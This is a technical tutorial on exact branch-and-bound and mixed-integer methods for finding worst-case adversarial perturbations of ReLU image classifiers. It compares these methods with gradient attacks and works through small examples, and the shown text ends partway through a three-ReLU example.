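# Exact branch-and-bound search for worst-case adversarial perturbations of ReLU networks

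## The worst-case perturbation and why gradient attacks can miss it

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that makes a neural network give a wrong answer. The input is usually an image, whose pixels are altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough for the network to put it in a different class. Most methods for finding such changes are heuristics, which often succeed but do not guarantee that they have found the worst change. For networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), branch and bound can find it exactly. This standard optimisation technique splits a problem into smaller ones and discards those that provably cannot contain a better answer than the best found so far. If the search runs to completion, it returns the most damaging change of a given size. If that change does not make the network give a wrong answer, no change of that size can.

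Finding the exact worst case matters most where a missed failure would do serious harm. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) gives the examples of a car that overlooks a lightly vandalised stop sign and a malware detector that can be fooled by a minor edit to a program.

### Scores, margins and the perturbation set

A neural network passes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, through a series of layers. As *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes, each unit takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant (the bias), and applies an activation function to the result. In a ReLU network, that function is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A ReLU is on when its input is positive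 and off otherwise. Training sets the weights and biases, which stay fixed during the later search for adversarial perturbations.

A classifier's last layer usually has no ReLU. It outputs a score for each class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. Many networks then convert the scores to probabilities with softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials. Softmax never changes the order of the classes, so an exact method can work with the raw scores.

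The attacker may change the input only up to a limit, most commonly measured by the maximum norm, which is the largest change to any single input value. If x is the original input and ε is the limit, the perturbation set S contains every input x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for each position i. For images with brightness between 0 and 1, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, also require every x′ᵢ to stay in that range. An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels. With ε = 0.1, the attacker may change all of them at once, each independently by up to a tenth of the brightness range.

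This set is a box, and it is popular in large part because a few linear inequalities describe it. It is a crude model of "looks the same to a person", since a slightly rotated digit looks the same but usually lies far outside the box. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, work with the box but call richer notions of similarity an important direction for research. Everything below is relative to the chosen set, so a proof for the box does not cover rotations that fall outside it.

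Let y be the true class, k a rival class, and f the scores. The margin of y over k at an input x′ is

m(x′) = f_y(x′) − f_k(x′).

The margin m(x′) is positive when the true class scores higher than the rival, and the attack succeeds when it is negative. *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) therefore formulates the attack as minimising m(x′) over all x′ in S. The input that achieves the minimum is the worst-case perturbation.

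Each rival class needs its own minimisation. A digit classifier has ten classes, so each image requires nine minimisations, and the smallest of the nine minima is the smallest margin overall. The problems are independent and can run in parallel. Tjeng and colleagues point out that a class can be ignored if it provably never has the top score anywhere in S, so some problems may be eliminated early. An attack needs a negative margin against only one rival, but a proof of robustness must show a positive margin against every rival over the whole set, which is the condition that *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025) uses.

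### Three questions that are easy to confuse

A toy network with one input and two ReLUs helps here. Let the true class have the constant score 1 and let the rival have the score ReLU(−x − 0.5) + 3·ReLU(x − 0.5), so that

m(x) = 1 − ReLU(−x − 0.5) − 3·ReLU(x − 0.5).

The original input is 0 and ε = 1. Both ReLUs are off between x = −0.5 and x = 0.5, and the margin stays at 1 there. It falls steeply to the right of this interval, reaching −0.5 at x = 1, and more gently to the left, reaching 0.5 at x = −1.

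We can ask three different questions about this example. The first is whether any successful attack exists, and one does, because x = 0.9 gives a margin of −0.2. The second is how small the margin can get. Its minimum is −0.5, which occurs only at x = 1. The third is how large ε must be for an attack to succeed. The margin crosses zero at x = 5/6, so an attack exists exactly when ε > 5/6, or about 0.833.

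Tsay, Thebelt and colleagues (2021), in *Partition-Based Formulations for Mixed-Integer Optimization of Trained ReLU Neural Networks*, treat these as three separate optimisation problems, and their experiments suggest that the three differ in difficulty. The yes/no search can stop once the sign of the smallest margin is certain, even if its value is not, which let them test larger networks. Finding the smallest successful change was much harder. On a digit classifier with two layers of 100 ReLUs, a standard encoding with a one-hour limit found the smallest margin for 92 of 100 images at a perturbation size of 2.5 (here the sum of all pixel changes, not the maximum). The same encoding finished only 7 problems when searching for the smallest successful perturbation, although the sizes it had to find averaged 2.73. The comparison is imperfect because the rival class was random in the first experiment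 and the runner-up in the second. Tsay and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the lack of a fixed limit on the inputs.

The sign of the smallest margin gives the yes/no answer. A program that only answers yes or no can also estimate the smallest margin, by running repeatedly with a different constant t subtracted from the true class's score. Each run then determines whether any input has a margin below t, which narrows the range that contains the smallest margin.

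Repeated yes/no answers about whether an attack exists at a given ε can also locate the smallest ε that allows one, as both Katz and colleagues and Tjeng and colleagues observe. This works because the perturbation sets are nested. Every input within 0.5 of the original is also within 0.6 of it, so an attack that works at one ε is also available at every larger one. There is therefore a single threshold, which binary search can find. In the toy network, the search starts with the range from 0 to 1 and tests the midpoint. No attack exists at 0.5, so the threshold is higher. There is still none at 0.75, but there is one at 0.875 and none at 0.8125. These four answers place the threshold between 0.8125 and 0.875, and each further answer halves that range.

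*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) applies the same procedure to the range from 0 to 0.01, with a fixed number of halvings, and reports the lower end, which is the largest ε proved safe. The meaning of that number depends on the verifier, the program that labels each ε safe or unsafe. Given enough time, a complete verifier either finds a successful attack or proves that none exists, so each "unsafe" comes with an actual attack. An incomplete verifier can fail to prove that a safe ε is safe, so its "unsafe" only means "not proved safe", and the search may end well below the real threshold.

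Time limits cause a similar problem for complete verifiers. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025) test several values of ε in parallel and stop queries made redundant by another result. They note that a gap always remains between the largest ε proven safe and the smallest ε with a successful attack. This gap is at least as wide as the spacing between tested values, and time-outs widen it. They still prefer the threshold to a yes/no answer at one fixed ε, because the yes/no answer cannot distinguish an image that is barely robust at that ε from one that remains robust at much larger values.

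### Projected gradient descent

The usual way to look for an attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. The gradient of the margin is a list with one entry per input value, and each entry gives the rate at which the margin changes as that value rises. PGD moves every value a small step α in the direction that lowers the margin, pulls back any value that has left the perturbation set, and repeats:

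x ← clip(x − α · sign(∇m(x))).

In practice one runs it from several random starting points in S and keeps the smallest margin found.

PGD is fast and often very effective. In a worked example in the tutorial chapter *From adversarial examples to training robust models*, an ordinary digit classifier gets 1.1% of its test images wrong. Twenty PGD steps of size 0.01, with ε = 0.1, raise the error to 71%. Anyone can verify a successful attack by running the network on the altered image.

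When PGD fails, a successful attack may still exist, and the toy network shows both of the standard reasons PGD can miss it. If PGD starts at the original input, 0, it does not move, because both ReLUs are off, the margin is flat and the gradient is zero. If it starts at −0.7, it moves left to −1, where the margin is 0.5 and every permitted move increases it. This point is a local minimum, but not the minimum over the whole permitted set. PGD reaches the successful attack at x = 1 only if it starts to the right of 0.5.

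A random start in this example succeeds one time in four, so twenty random starts would all fail with a probability of about 0.3%. Restarts may be less reliable with 784 inputs, because the starting points that lead to a successful attack could make up a tiny share of the box, and nobody knows that share in advance.

The function that an attack follows can also create flat regions. Many attacks follow the cross-entropy loss, which training minimises and which is almost zero wherever the network is very confident. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) reports that the average size of the gradient was 2.07 on images where a one-step gradient attack succeeded and 0.034 on images where it failed. Following the margin instead removes this cause of flatness, but it does not help where ReLUs are off, as in the toy network.

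Some attacks fail because of avoidable mistakes. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) proposes a zero gradient as an automatic warning sign, and finds that many attacks return the last point they visited even when an earlier one had succeeded. Even after such defects are fixed, a failed attack does not show that the network is robust. *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2021) reports that some attacks fail for reasons other than robustness even when nothing obscures the gradients.

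The best evidence in PGD's favour comes from Mądry and colleagues, who ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images. The end points lay far apart, yet their losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do significantly better, though they conceded that isolated points with a much higher loss might exist. The experiment would miss such points if gradient steps almost never reached them, so the clustering supports the conjecture about gradient attacks but is weak evidence about the worst case.

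The tutorial's second classifier was trained with PGD attacks, and afterwards PGD could raise its error only to 2.8%. Doubling the number of steps barely changed the figure. PGD found no successful attack on the other 97% of the images, but that doesn't prove none exists. Locus Lab (2019) warns that a weak attack can make a defence look successful when a stronger attack would have broken it, and exact searches have since found attacks that long PGD runs missed.

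### Upper and lower bounds on the smallest margin

Even when PGD fails to find an adversarial example, it gives an upper bound on m*, the smallest margin in the perturbation set. Every input it visits has a margin of at least m*, so the smallest margin it finds is also at least m*.

Proving a lower bound requires a different argument, one that covers all the inputs in the set at once. The standard tool is a relaxation, an easier problem that allows everything the network can do and more, so its minimum cannot be higher than m*. *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms* (2021) describes using fast searches such as PGD to look for an attack and relaxations to try to prove that there is none.

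In the toy network, if PGD starts on the left and stops at x = −1, the upper bound on the smallest margin is 0.5. For x between −1 and 1, each ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 0.5. Treating the two outputs as if they could vary independently gives a lower bound of 1 − 0.5 − 3·0.5 = −1. The smallest margin therefore lies between −1 and 0.5, so these bounds do not determine its sign.

The two ReLUs are never on together, since one is on only when x is below −0.5 and the other only when x is above 0.5. At most one subtraction therefore applies at any input, which raises the lower bound to 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. Evaluating the network at x = 1 gives a margin of −0.5, which becomes the new upper bound. The two bounds are now equal, which proves that m* = −0.5. An exact method can make the bounds equal for any ReLU network given enough time, but that time can be enormous because the problem is NP-hard.

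The bounds can give a yes/no answer without meeting. A negative upper bound is an attack, and a positive lower bound is a proof of safety against that rival. If zero lies between them, the question stays open, and this happens often on real networks. Zhang and colleagues tested an MNIST classifier that was right on 9,633 of 10,000 test images, allowing perturbations of up to ε = 0.3. A set of strong attacks, including PGD variants with 500 random restarts of 1,000 steps each, succeeded on 2,271 images, and a leading verifier proved 6,746 others safe. The remaining 616 images, about 6% of those the classifier had got right, had neither an attack nor a proof.

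Much of the literature states the problem as a maximisation instead of a minimisation. Mądry and colleagues and the tutorial maximise a loss that grows as the network's answer gets worse, while Tsay and colleagues maximise the rival class's score minus the true class's score. The bounds then swap, so an attack gives a lower bound on the maximum and a relaxation gives an upper bound.

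## Turning the network into a finite set of linear problems

An exact answer is possible because a ReLU has only two modes, on and off, and is linear in both. If we fix the mode of every ReLU, the whole network is linear, and finding the smallest margin becomes a linear problem that standard software solves quickly.

### One linear program for each activation pattern

An activation pattern specifies which ReLUs are on and which are off. The toy network, with m(x) = 1 − ReLU(−x − 0.5) − 3·ReLU(x − 0.5) and x between −1 and 1, has two ReLUs, so it has four patterns.

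| First ReLU | Second ReLU | Inputs with this pattern | Margin there | Smallest margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | −0.5 to 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| on | off | −1 to −0.5 | x + 1.5 | 0.5, at x = −1 |
| off | on | 0.5 to 1 | 2.5 − 3x | −0.5, at x = 1 |
| on | on | none | – | – |

The smallest number in the last column, −0.5, is the exact worst case. The local minimum at x = −1, which can trap PGD, is just one of the candidates.

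The same holds for a network of any depth. If h is the list of outputs of one layer, the next layer outputs D(Wh + b), where W holds the weights, b the biases, and D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each ReLU that is on and a 0 for each that is off. Fixing the pattern makes every D constant. Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues (2023) show in *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* that the layers then combine into a single affine function Tx + t, where T is the product of the matrices DW of all the layers. The margin is a difference between two outputs, so it is also affine.

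The pattern also limits which inputs are allowed. The input to each ReLU must be at least zero if the ReLU is on and at most zero if it is off. Under a fixed pattern, each ReLU's input is an affine function of x, so each of these conditions is a linear inequality. Together with the inequalities of the perturbation set, they define a polytope, a region with flat faces. Minimising an affine function over a polytope is a linear program. As Ehlers (2017) notes in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, such programs can be solved in polynomial time, although the older simplex method, which takes exponential time in the worst case, is often faster in practice.

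An input at which some ReLU receives exactly zero belongs to two patterns, but both give the same margin because the ReLU outputs zero either way.

With k free ReLUs there are at most 2^k linear programs. Every input in the perturbation set belongs to at least one pattern, so the smallest of the programs' optimal values is exactly m*. Some of the programs have no solution, like the on–on case above. Huchette and colleagues give an example with two inputs and three ReLUs, where three lines divide the plane into seven regions, so one of the eight patterns never occurs. A single layer of n ReLUs on d inputs has at most C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d) patterns, which is far below 2^n when n is much larger than d. This bound helps little with images, because with 784 pixels a layer of up to 784 ReLUs can in principle produce all 2^n patterns.

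Solving the programs one by one is therefore impractical for all but tiny networks. The aircraft collision-avoidance networks in *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) have only 300 ReLUs each, which is small by the standards of image recognition, but that already allows up to 2^300, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, linear programs.

### The mixed-integer encoding

A mixed-integer linear program is a linear program in which some of the variables must be whole numbers. It can hold all the patterns at once. Each ReLU gets a binary variable a, which is 1 for on and 0 for off. Let z be the ReLU's input and y its output, and suppose that l ≤ z ≤ u throughout the perturbation set, with l below zero and u above it. Tjeng and colleagues encode y = max(0, z) as

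y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ u·a,  y ≤ z − l(1 − a),  a ∈ {0, 1}.

The inequalities reproduce the ReLU exactly for both values of a. If a = 1, the last inequality becomes y ≤ z, which together with y ≥ z gives y = z. Since y ≥ 0, this is possible only when z ≥ 0. The remaining condition, y ≤ u, holds anyway. If a = 0, the third inequality becomes y ≤ 0, so y = 0, and y ≥ z then requires z ≤ 0. The last inequality becomes y ≤ z − l, which holds because z is never below l.

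In the toy network, each ReLU's input ranges from −1.5 to 0.5. The full program is to minimise 1 − y₁ − 3y₂ subject to

−1 ≤ x ≤ 1,

y₁ ≥ 0,  y₁ ≥ −x − 0.5,  y₁ ≤ 0.5a₁,  y₁ ≤ −x − 0.5 + 1.5(1 − a₁),

y₂ ≥ 0,  y₂ ≥ x − 0.5,  y₂ ≤ 0.5a₂,  y₂ ≤ x − 0.5 + 1.5(1 − a₂),

with a₁ and a₂ equal to 0 or 1. Each of the four choices for a₁ and a₂ gives back one row of the table. The program needs one binary variable and four inequalities per ReLU, so its size grows in proportion to the network, while the number of patterns inside it doubles with every ReLU.

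Fischetti and Jo (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs*, point out that it is easy to find a feasible solution to these programs, unlike many mixed-integer problems. Any permitted input gives one, because running the network on it determines every other variable. A gradient attack can therefore supply good starting solutions. However, if an activation pattern is picked at random, there may be no permitted input that produces it.

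Solvers usually begin by letting a take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the whole program into one ordinary linear program whose minimum is a lower bound on m*. The price is that y no longer has to equal max(0, z). For a given z, the two upper limits on y meet at a = (z − l)/(u − l), where they allow

y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

This is the straight line from the point (l, 0) to the point (u, u). The permitted pairs of z and y fill the triangle between that line and the graph of the ReLU. This triangle is the smallest convex region containing the graph. At x = 0 in the toy network, the first ReLU receives −0.5 and should output 0, but with a = 0.5 the relaxed program allows any output up to 0.25.

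Loose values of l and u make the relaxation much weaker. If we replace −1.5 and 0.5 with −10 and 10, the encoding stays exact for a = 0 and a = 1, but the relaxed output at the same point can reach 4.75. Using one symmetric limit, the larger of −l and u, is a milder shortcut, but when Tjeng and colleagues tried it, the average number of subproblems per image rose from about 2 to about 1,279.

The triangle is the best relaxation of a ReLU only when the ReLU is treated as a function of the single number z. In a network, z is a weighted sum of many earlier outputs, and the encoding uses only the range of that sum. Huchette and colleagues describe a larger encoding that splits each earlier output into an "on" part and an "off" part. It gives the tightest possible relaxation of a single ReLU, but they report that it often performs worse than expected.

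### Stable and unstable ReLUs

A ReLU needs no binary variable if its bounds show that it is stable, meaning always on or always off throughout the perturbation set. If l ≥ 0, it is always on and y = z. If u ≤ 0, it is always off and y = 0. In either case, one linear equation replaces the four inequalities. A ReLU is unstable if l < 0 < u. This classification depends partly on how tight the bounds are, so a ReLU that never switches on still counts as unstable if the best available u is above zero.

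A larger perturbation set widens the range of inputs each ReLU can receive, so the number of unstable ReLUs grows with ε, though it can still be a small share of the total. In a convolutional digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs, trained to minimise a provable bound on the worst-case loss, Tjeng and colleagues found an average of 121 unstable ReLUs per image at ε = 0.1. A classifier with the same architecture trained on PGD attacks had 546. In a 107,496-ReLU network for small colour photographs, about 1,906 were unstable at ε = 8/255. The exponent in 2^k is the number of unstable ReLUs, so a network's size alone is a weak predictor of how hard it is to search.

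Fixing one ReLU can also fix others. *Learning to Split* (Swisa and Katz, 2025) gives an example with inputs x₁ between −1 and 1 and x₂ between 0 and 1, and two ReLUs that receive 2x₁ and x₁ − x₂. Both are unstable at the start. If the first is off, then x₁ ≤ 0, so x₁ − x₂ cannot be positive and the second is off too.

### Tightening the bounds

The encoding needs l and u for every unstable ReLU, and tight bounds take more computation than loose ones. The fastest method is interval arithmetic. To get the upper bound on a weighted sum, it sets every input with a positive weight to its highest value and every input with a negative weight to its lowest. For the lower bound it does the opposite. It then passes the resulting ranges through the ReLUs to the next layer. In the first layer the bounds are exact for a box, because the pixels vary independently. In later layers they are usually looser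 than necessary, because the inputs to a sum depend on the same pixels and may be unable to reach their extremes together.

Suppose the toy network had a further ReLU in a second layer, with input y₁ + y₂ − 0.75. Each of y₁ and y₂ can reach 0.5, so interval arithmetic gives a range from −0.75 to 0.25 and the new ReLU counts as unstable. A linear program with fractional a₁ and a₂ gives a tighter upper bound. The upper line of the triangle gives y₁ ≤ 0.25(1 − x) and y₂ ≤ 0.25(1 + x), so their sum never exceeds 0.5. The new ReLU's input is therefore at most −0.25, so it is always off and needs no binary variable.

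This method requires up to two linear programs per ReLU, one for each bound. Tjeng and colleagues therefore run it only where it can still help, a scheme they call progressive bounds tightening. They go through the network layer by layer and do the following for each ReLU:

1. Compute u by interval arithmetic. If u ≤ 0, the ReLU is always off, so stop.
2. Compute l by interval arithmetic. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU is always on, so stop.
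3. If the sign is still open, compute u again by linear programming, and then l if u is still positive, keeping the better value each time.

Stopping early does not weaken the ReLU's own encoding, because a tighter u would not change the equation y = z. In their test, stopping early cut the time spent on bounds by more than half, and the later search was no larger.

Fischetti and Jo go further and compute each bound by solving a mixed-integer program for the layers before it. Such a program can take very long to solve, but if the solver runs out of time, the best bound it has proved so far is still valid. On a digit classifier with 70 ReLUs, the tightened bounds raised the share of attack problems solved within five minutes from 7% to 67%. The five minutes exclude the time spent computing the bounds, but Fischetti and Jo computed them only once per network because they hold for every possible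 image.

Bounds that hold for every image are necessarily looser than bounds for the neighbourhood of one image. Tjeng and colleagues recompute the bounds for each perturbation set. When they used bounds for all images instead, the average number of subproblems rose from about 2 to about 650. Ehlers tightens the bounds further by adding the condition being checked to the linear programs. If that condition is a negative margin, the bounds hold only for successful attacks, which is sufficient when searching for one.

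### Rival classes and maxima

A search for a successful attack can ignore a rival class A if bounds on the final scores show that A's highest possible score is below the lowest possible score of some other class B. A search for the exact smallest margin can ignore A only if B is also a rival, because the margin against A is then always larger than the margin against B. If B is the true class, the margin against A is always positive but might still be the smallest. Tjeng and colleagues could eliminate an average of 6.6 classes per image in the classifier with 121 unstable ReLUs, but none in another network with a single layer of 500 ReLUs.

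Instead of a separate program for each remaining rival, a single program can cover them all by using the highest rival score. To encode v = max(s₁, …, sₙ), where each sᵢ is at least lᵢ, Tjeng and colleagues use one binary variable per score:

v ≥ sᵢ,  v ≤ sᵢ + (1 − aᵢ)(Uᵢ − lᵢ),  a₁ + … + aₙ = 1.

Here Uᵢ is the largest upper bound among the other scores. Exactly one aᵢ equals 1, and for that i the inequalities give v = sᵢ. For the others, the right-hand side is at least Uᵢ, so the inequality has no effect. The same encoding also works for max pooling, a common layer in image classifiers that keeps only the largest value in each small group of inputs.

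### Other perturbation limits

The maximum norm needs nothing extra, because linear inequalities already describe the box. The L1 norm, the sum of all the pixel changes, needs an extra variable dᵢ per pixel, with

−dᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ − xᵢ ≤ dᵢ  and  d₁ + … + dₙ ≤ ε.

Both are linear. Under the L2 norm, the ordinary straight-line distance, the squared changes must sum to at most ε², which is a quadratic condition. Each activation pattern then gives a convex quadratic problem instead of a linear program, so the solver must handle quadratic terms. None of the three norms adds a binary variable.

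To find the smallest successful perturbation instead, one minimizes the distance from the original input, with the wrong answer as a constraint. Fischetti and Jo did this with the L1 norm and required the score of a chosen wrong digit to be at least 20% above every other score. Changing two or three well-chosen pixels was often enough. When they also limited each pixel's change to 0.2, more pixels had to change.

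### Which networks fit

The method works for any network built from components that are linear on each of finitely many regions. A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights at every position of an image, and Ehlers treats it as a set of linear units that share weights. Average pooling is also linear. The shortcuts in residual networks, which add an earlier layer's output to a later one, are linear, and so is batch normalisation, because its scaling factors are constant after training.

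Linear constraints can handle a final softmax layer, even for questions about probabilities. *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess, 2017) shows that one class is at least α times as probable as another exactly when its score is higher by at least ln α. An attack therefore makes the rival at least twice as probable as the true class exactly when the margin is −ln 2 (about −0.69) or lower.

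No finite set of linear pieces reproduces a smooth activation function exactly, but one can bound its outputs. For the sigmoid, an S-shaped function, Albarghouthi allows any output between 0.5 and 0.73 when the input lies between 0 and 1, and uses similar ranges for other inputs. A proof of robustness under this encoding also holds for the real network, but an apparent attack may rely on outputs that the network never produces. Cheng and colleagues approximate the arctangent with quadratic formulas whose error is below 0.0038. These errors pass through the later layers, so their results for such networks are also approximate.

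### Where the encoding came from

Albarghouthi traces the first encoding of a neural network as constraints to Pulina and Tacchella in 2010, whose networks, according to Ehlers, had six units. Two approaches to ReLU networks followed in 2017. Ehlers used a satisfiability solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical conditions can all hold together. The solver selects modes for the ReLUs, and a linear program tests whether they are compatible. If they are not, a new rule excludes that combination from then on. Katz and colleagues instead extended the simplex method to let a ReLU's output temporarily differ from the value its input requires, while the algorithm repairs these mismatches one by one. Their program splits a ReLU into its two cases only occasionally.

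The other line of work used mixed-integer programming. In *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks*, Lomuscio and Maganti (2017) used a single "sufficiently large" constant M for all the bounds and proved that the program has a solution exactly when the network can produce the output in question. Cheng and colleagues gave each ReLU its own constant, computed by interval arithmetic, and dropped the binary variables of stable ReLUs. Fischetti and Jo used separate limits for the positive and negative sides. Tjeng and colleagues combined separate limits, progressive tightening, and bounds computed only over the perturbation set. Their program found the smallest successful perturbations two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex.

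## The branch-and-bound loop, worked through on a small network

The mixed-integer encoding represents every activation pattern in one program, but a solver still has to search those patterns, preferably without visiting them all. Branch and bound organises the search as a tree. The root is the original problem, in which every unstable ReLU is free. Each node below it fixes some ReLUs on or off and leaves the rest free, so discarding a node rules out every activation pattern that agrees with its fixed ReLUs.

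Ailsa Land and Alison Doig published branch and bound in 1960 for problems with whole-number variables, and general mixed-integer solvers run a version of it. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu et al., 2020) describes the method for neural networks, and the steps below follow that paper closely.

### The algorithm

The search keeps an incumbent, which is the smallest margin found so far at an actual input, and a list of open nodes. The incumbent can start at infinity or at the result of a gradient attack. Starting with the root, the search does the following:

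1. Bound the node. Recompute the range of each ReLU's input under the node's conditions, build the relaxation from those ranges, and minimise the margin over it. The result is a lower bound L for the node, together with an input x̂ at which the relaxation reaches L.
2. Test a candidate input. Run x̂ through the real network to get its true margin m(x̂).
3. Update the incumbent. If m(x̂) is below the incumbent, it becomes the new incumbent.
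4. Prune. Discard the node if its relaxation has no solution or if L is at least the incumbent. Otherwise add it to the open nodes. If the incumbent has just improved, apply the same test to the nodes already on the list.
5. Split. If no open nodes remain, stop and return the incumbent. Otherwise take one off the list, pick one of its unstable ReLUs, and create two new nodes, one with that ReLU off and one with it on. Go through steps 1 to 4 with each, then repeat this step.

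The candidate x̂ in step 2 takes almost no extra computation, because the relaxation already produces it and evaluating it takes one pass through the network. In a deep network, x̂ may violate the node's own conditions, since the relaxed values inside the network differ from the real ones. Its margin is still a valid upper bound on m*, the smallest margin anywhere in the perturbation set, because x̂ lies in that set. One can also run a gradient attack at this step to look for a better candidate.

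### Why it ends, and why the answer is optimal

Suppose the root has k unstable ReLUs. Every split fixes one more, so each path down the tree has at most k splits, and the tree has at most 2^(k+1) − 1 nodes. Once every ReLU in a node is fixed or stable, the relaxation is the exact linear program for one activation pattern. If that program has a solution, its minimiser is a real input whose margin equals L. Step 3 then lowers the incumbent to L or below, and step 4 discards the node. The search therefore never has to split such a node, so it must end.

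To see that the answer is optimal, follow a worst-case input x*, whose margin is m*. It lies in the root. Whenever the search splits a node that contains x*, at least one of the two new nodes also contains it, because the ReLU is either on or off at x*. No open nodes remain at the end, so at some point the search discarded a node that contained x*. That node's relaxation had a solution, since x* was one, so the reason must have been that L was at least the incumbent. But L cannot exceed the margin of any input in the node, which gives

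incumbent ≤ L ≤ m*.

The incumbent is also the margin of an actual input, so it can never be below m*. It must therefore equal m*.

Nothing in this argument depends on which node the search takes next or which ReLU it splits. Those choices affect only the running time.

The argument requires that, at a node with every ReLU fixed, the bound respects the conditions imposed by the splits. Suppose the margin is 0.5 + ReLU(x) for x between −1 and 1, so its minimum is 0.5. With the ReLU on, the margin is 0.5 + x and the condition is x ≥ 0, so the correct bound is again 0.5. A method that makes the ReLU linear but ignores the condition minimises 0.5 + x over the whole interval and gets −0.5. Since no ReLUs are left to split, the method cannot improve this bound by splitting further, and so it cannot prove the network safe.

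The fast bounding methods that run well on graphics processors have this defect in their basic form. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved in *Fast and Complete* that a search using only such bounds is incomplete, although some earlier work had assumed that splitting every ReLU was enough. Their program uses fast bounds for most nodes and linear programming when the search gets stuck. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) instead add the split conditions to the fast bounds through adjustable multipliers in *Beta-CROWN*.

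### Three reasons to discard a node

The first reason to discard a node is that it is infeasible, meaning that no input satisfies all the modes the search has fixed. The solver detects this when the node's linear program has no solution. If the linear program is a relaxation, this test may not detect an infeasible node until the search has fixed more modes, but it never discards a feasible one.

When searching for the exact smallest margin, the algorithm also discards any node whose lower bound is at least the incumbent margin. Such a node may still contain successful attacks, but none with a smaller margin than the incumbent.

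To decide only whether an attack exists, the search can discard a node as soon as its lower bound is above zero. Bunel and colleagues get this test from the same algorithm by starting the incumbent at 0. Any candidate with a negative margin is then a successful attack and ends the search. If the search runs out of nodes first, no attack exists. They also point out that, instead of testing the lower bound, one can add the constraint that the margin is at most zero to the relaxation and check whether it is still feasible.

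In practice, a verifier starts with the steps that take the least computation. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence for α,β-CROWN, a widely used verifier. The verifier first runs PGD to look for an attack, then computes bounds for the whole input set without splitting it. It starts branch and bound only if neither step gives an answer. During branch and bound, it looks for attacks again in the smaller regions, where they may be easier to find.

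### A network with three ReLUs

Let the inputs x₁ and x₂ each range from −1 to 1, and let the margin be

m(x₁, x₂) = 2.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 6·ReLU(−x₁ − 0.5).

Call the three ReLUs 1, 2 and 3, in the order in which they appear, and their outputs y₁, y₂ and y₃.

PGD with small steps does badly here. If it starts in the strip where x₁ is below −0.5, which is only a quarter of the square, ReLU 3 is on and dominates the gradient, so PGD moves left to x₁ = −1, where the margin is −0.5. From most other starts, PGD moves right and stops at x₁ = 1 with a margin of 0.5. In a small region just left of the centre, a sixteenth of the square, all three ReLUs are off and the margin stays at 2.5.

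Branch and bound starts at the root. The inputs to ReLUs 1 and 2 range from −2 to 2, and the input to ReLU 3 ranges from −1.5 to 0.5, so all three are unstable. The upper lines of their triangles are

y₁ ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2,  y₂ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2,  y₃ ≤ (1 − x₁)/4.

The relaxed margin is lowest when each output is as large as its line allows. Substituting the three lines gives

2.5 − (x₁ + 2) − 1.5(1 − x₁) = −1 + 0.5x₁,

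which is smallest at x₁ = −1. The lower bound is therefore −1.5. The real network has a margin of −0.5 at x₁ = −1, whatever x₂ is, so −0.5 becomes the incumbent.

This attack settles the yes/no question after a single node. The smallest margin could still be anywhere between −1.5 and −0.5.

The search now splits ReLU 3. If it is off, then x₁ ≥ −0.5, and the inputs to ReLUs 1 and 2 range only from −1.5 to 2. The new triangles give a lower bound of 2.5 − (4/7)(2x₁ + 3), which is smallest at x₁ = 1, where it is about −0.357. This is above the incumbent of −0.5, so the search discards the node. The node may still contain attacks, but none that improve on −0.5.

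If ReLU 3 is on, then x₁ ≤ −0.5 and its output is exactly −x₁ − 0.5. The inputs to ReLUs 1 and 2 now range from −2 to 0.5, so their triangles are much thinner and give y₁ + y₂ ≤ 0.4x₁ + 0.8. The relaxed margin is 4.7 + 5.6x₁, which has a minimum of −0.9 at x₁ = −1.

This split is useful only because we recompute the ranges. With the root's ranges, y₁ + y₂ could still reach x₁ + 2, and the bound for this node would stay at −1.5. Fixing ReLU 3 removes its own error, but at x₁ = −1 that error was already zero, and all the slack was in the other two ReLUs.

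The node with ReLU 3 on stays open because its lower bound, −0.9, is below the incumbent, −0.5. The search splits ReLU 1 there. If ReLU 1 is on, x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0. Since x₁ is at most −0.5, x₂ must be at least 0.5, so x₁ − x₂ is at most −1. ReLU 2 is therefore off without a split, as in the earlier example from Swisa and Katz. Every ReLU is now linear, and the margin is 5.5 + 5x₁ − x₂. Its minimum is −0.5, at x₁ = −1 and x₂ = 1. This equals the incumbent, so the search discards this branch.

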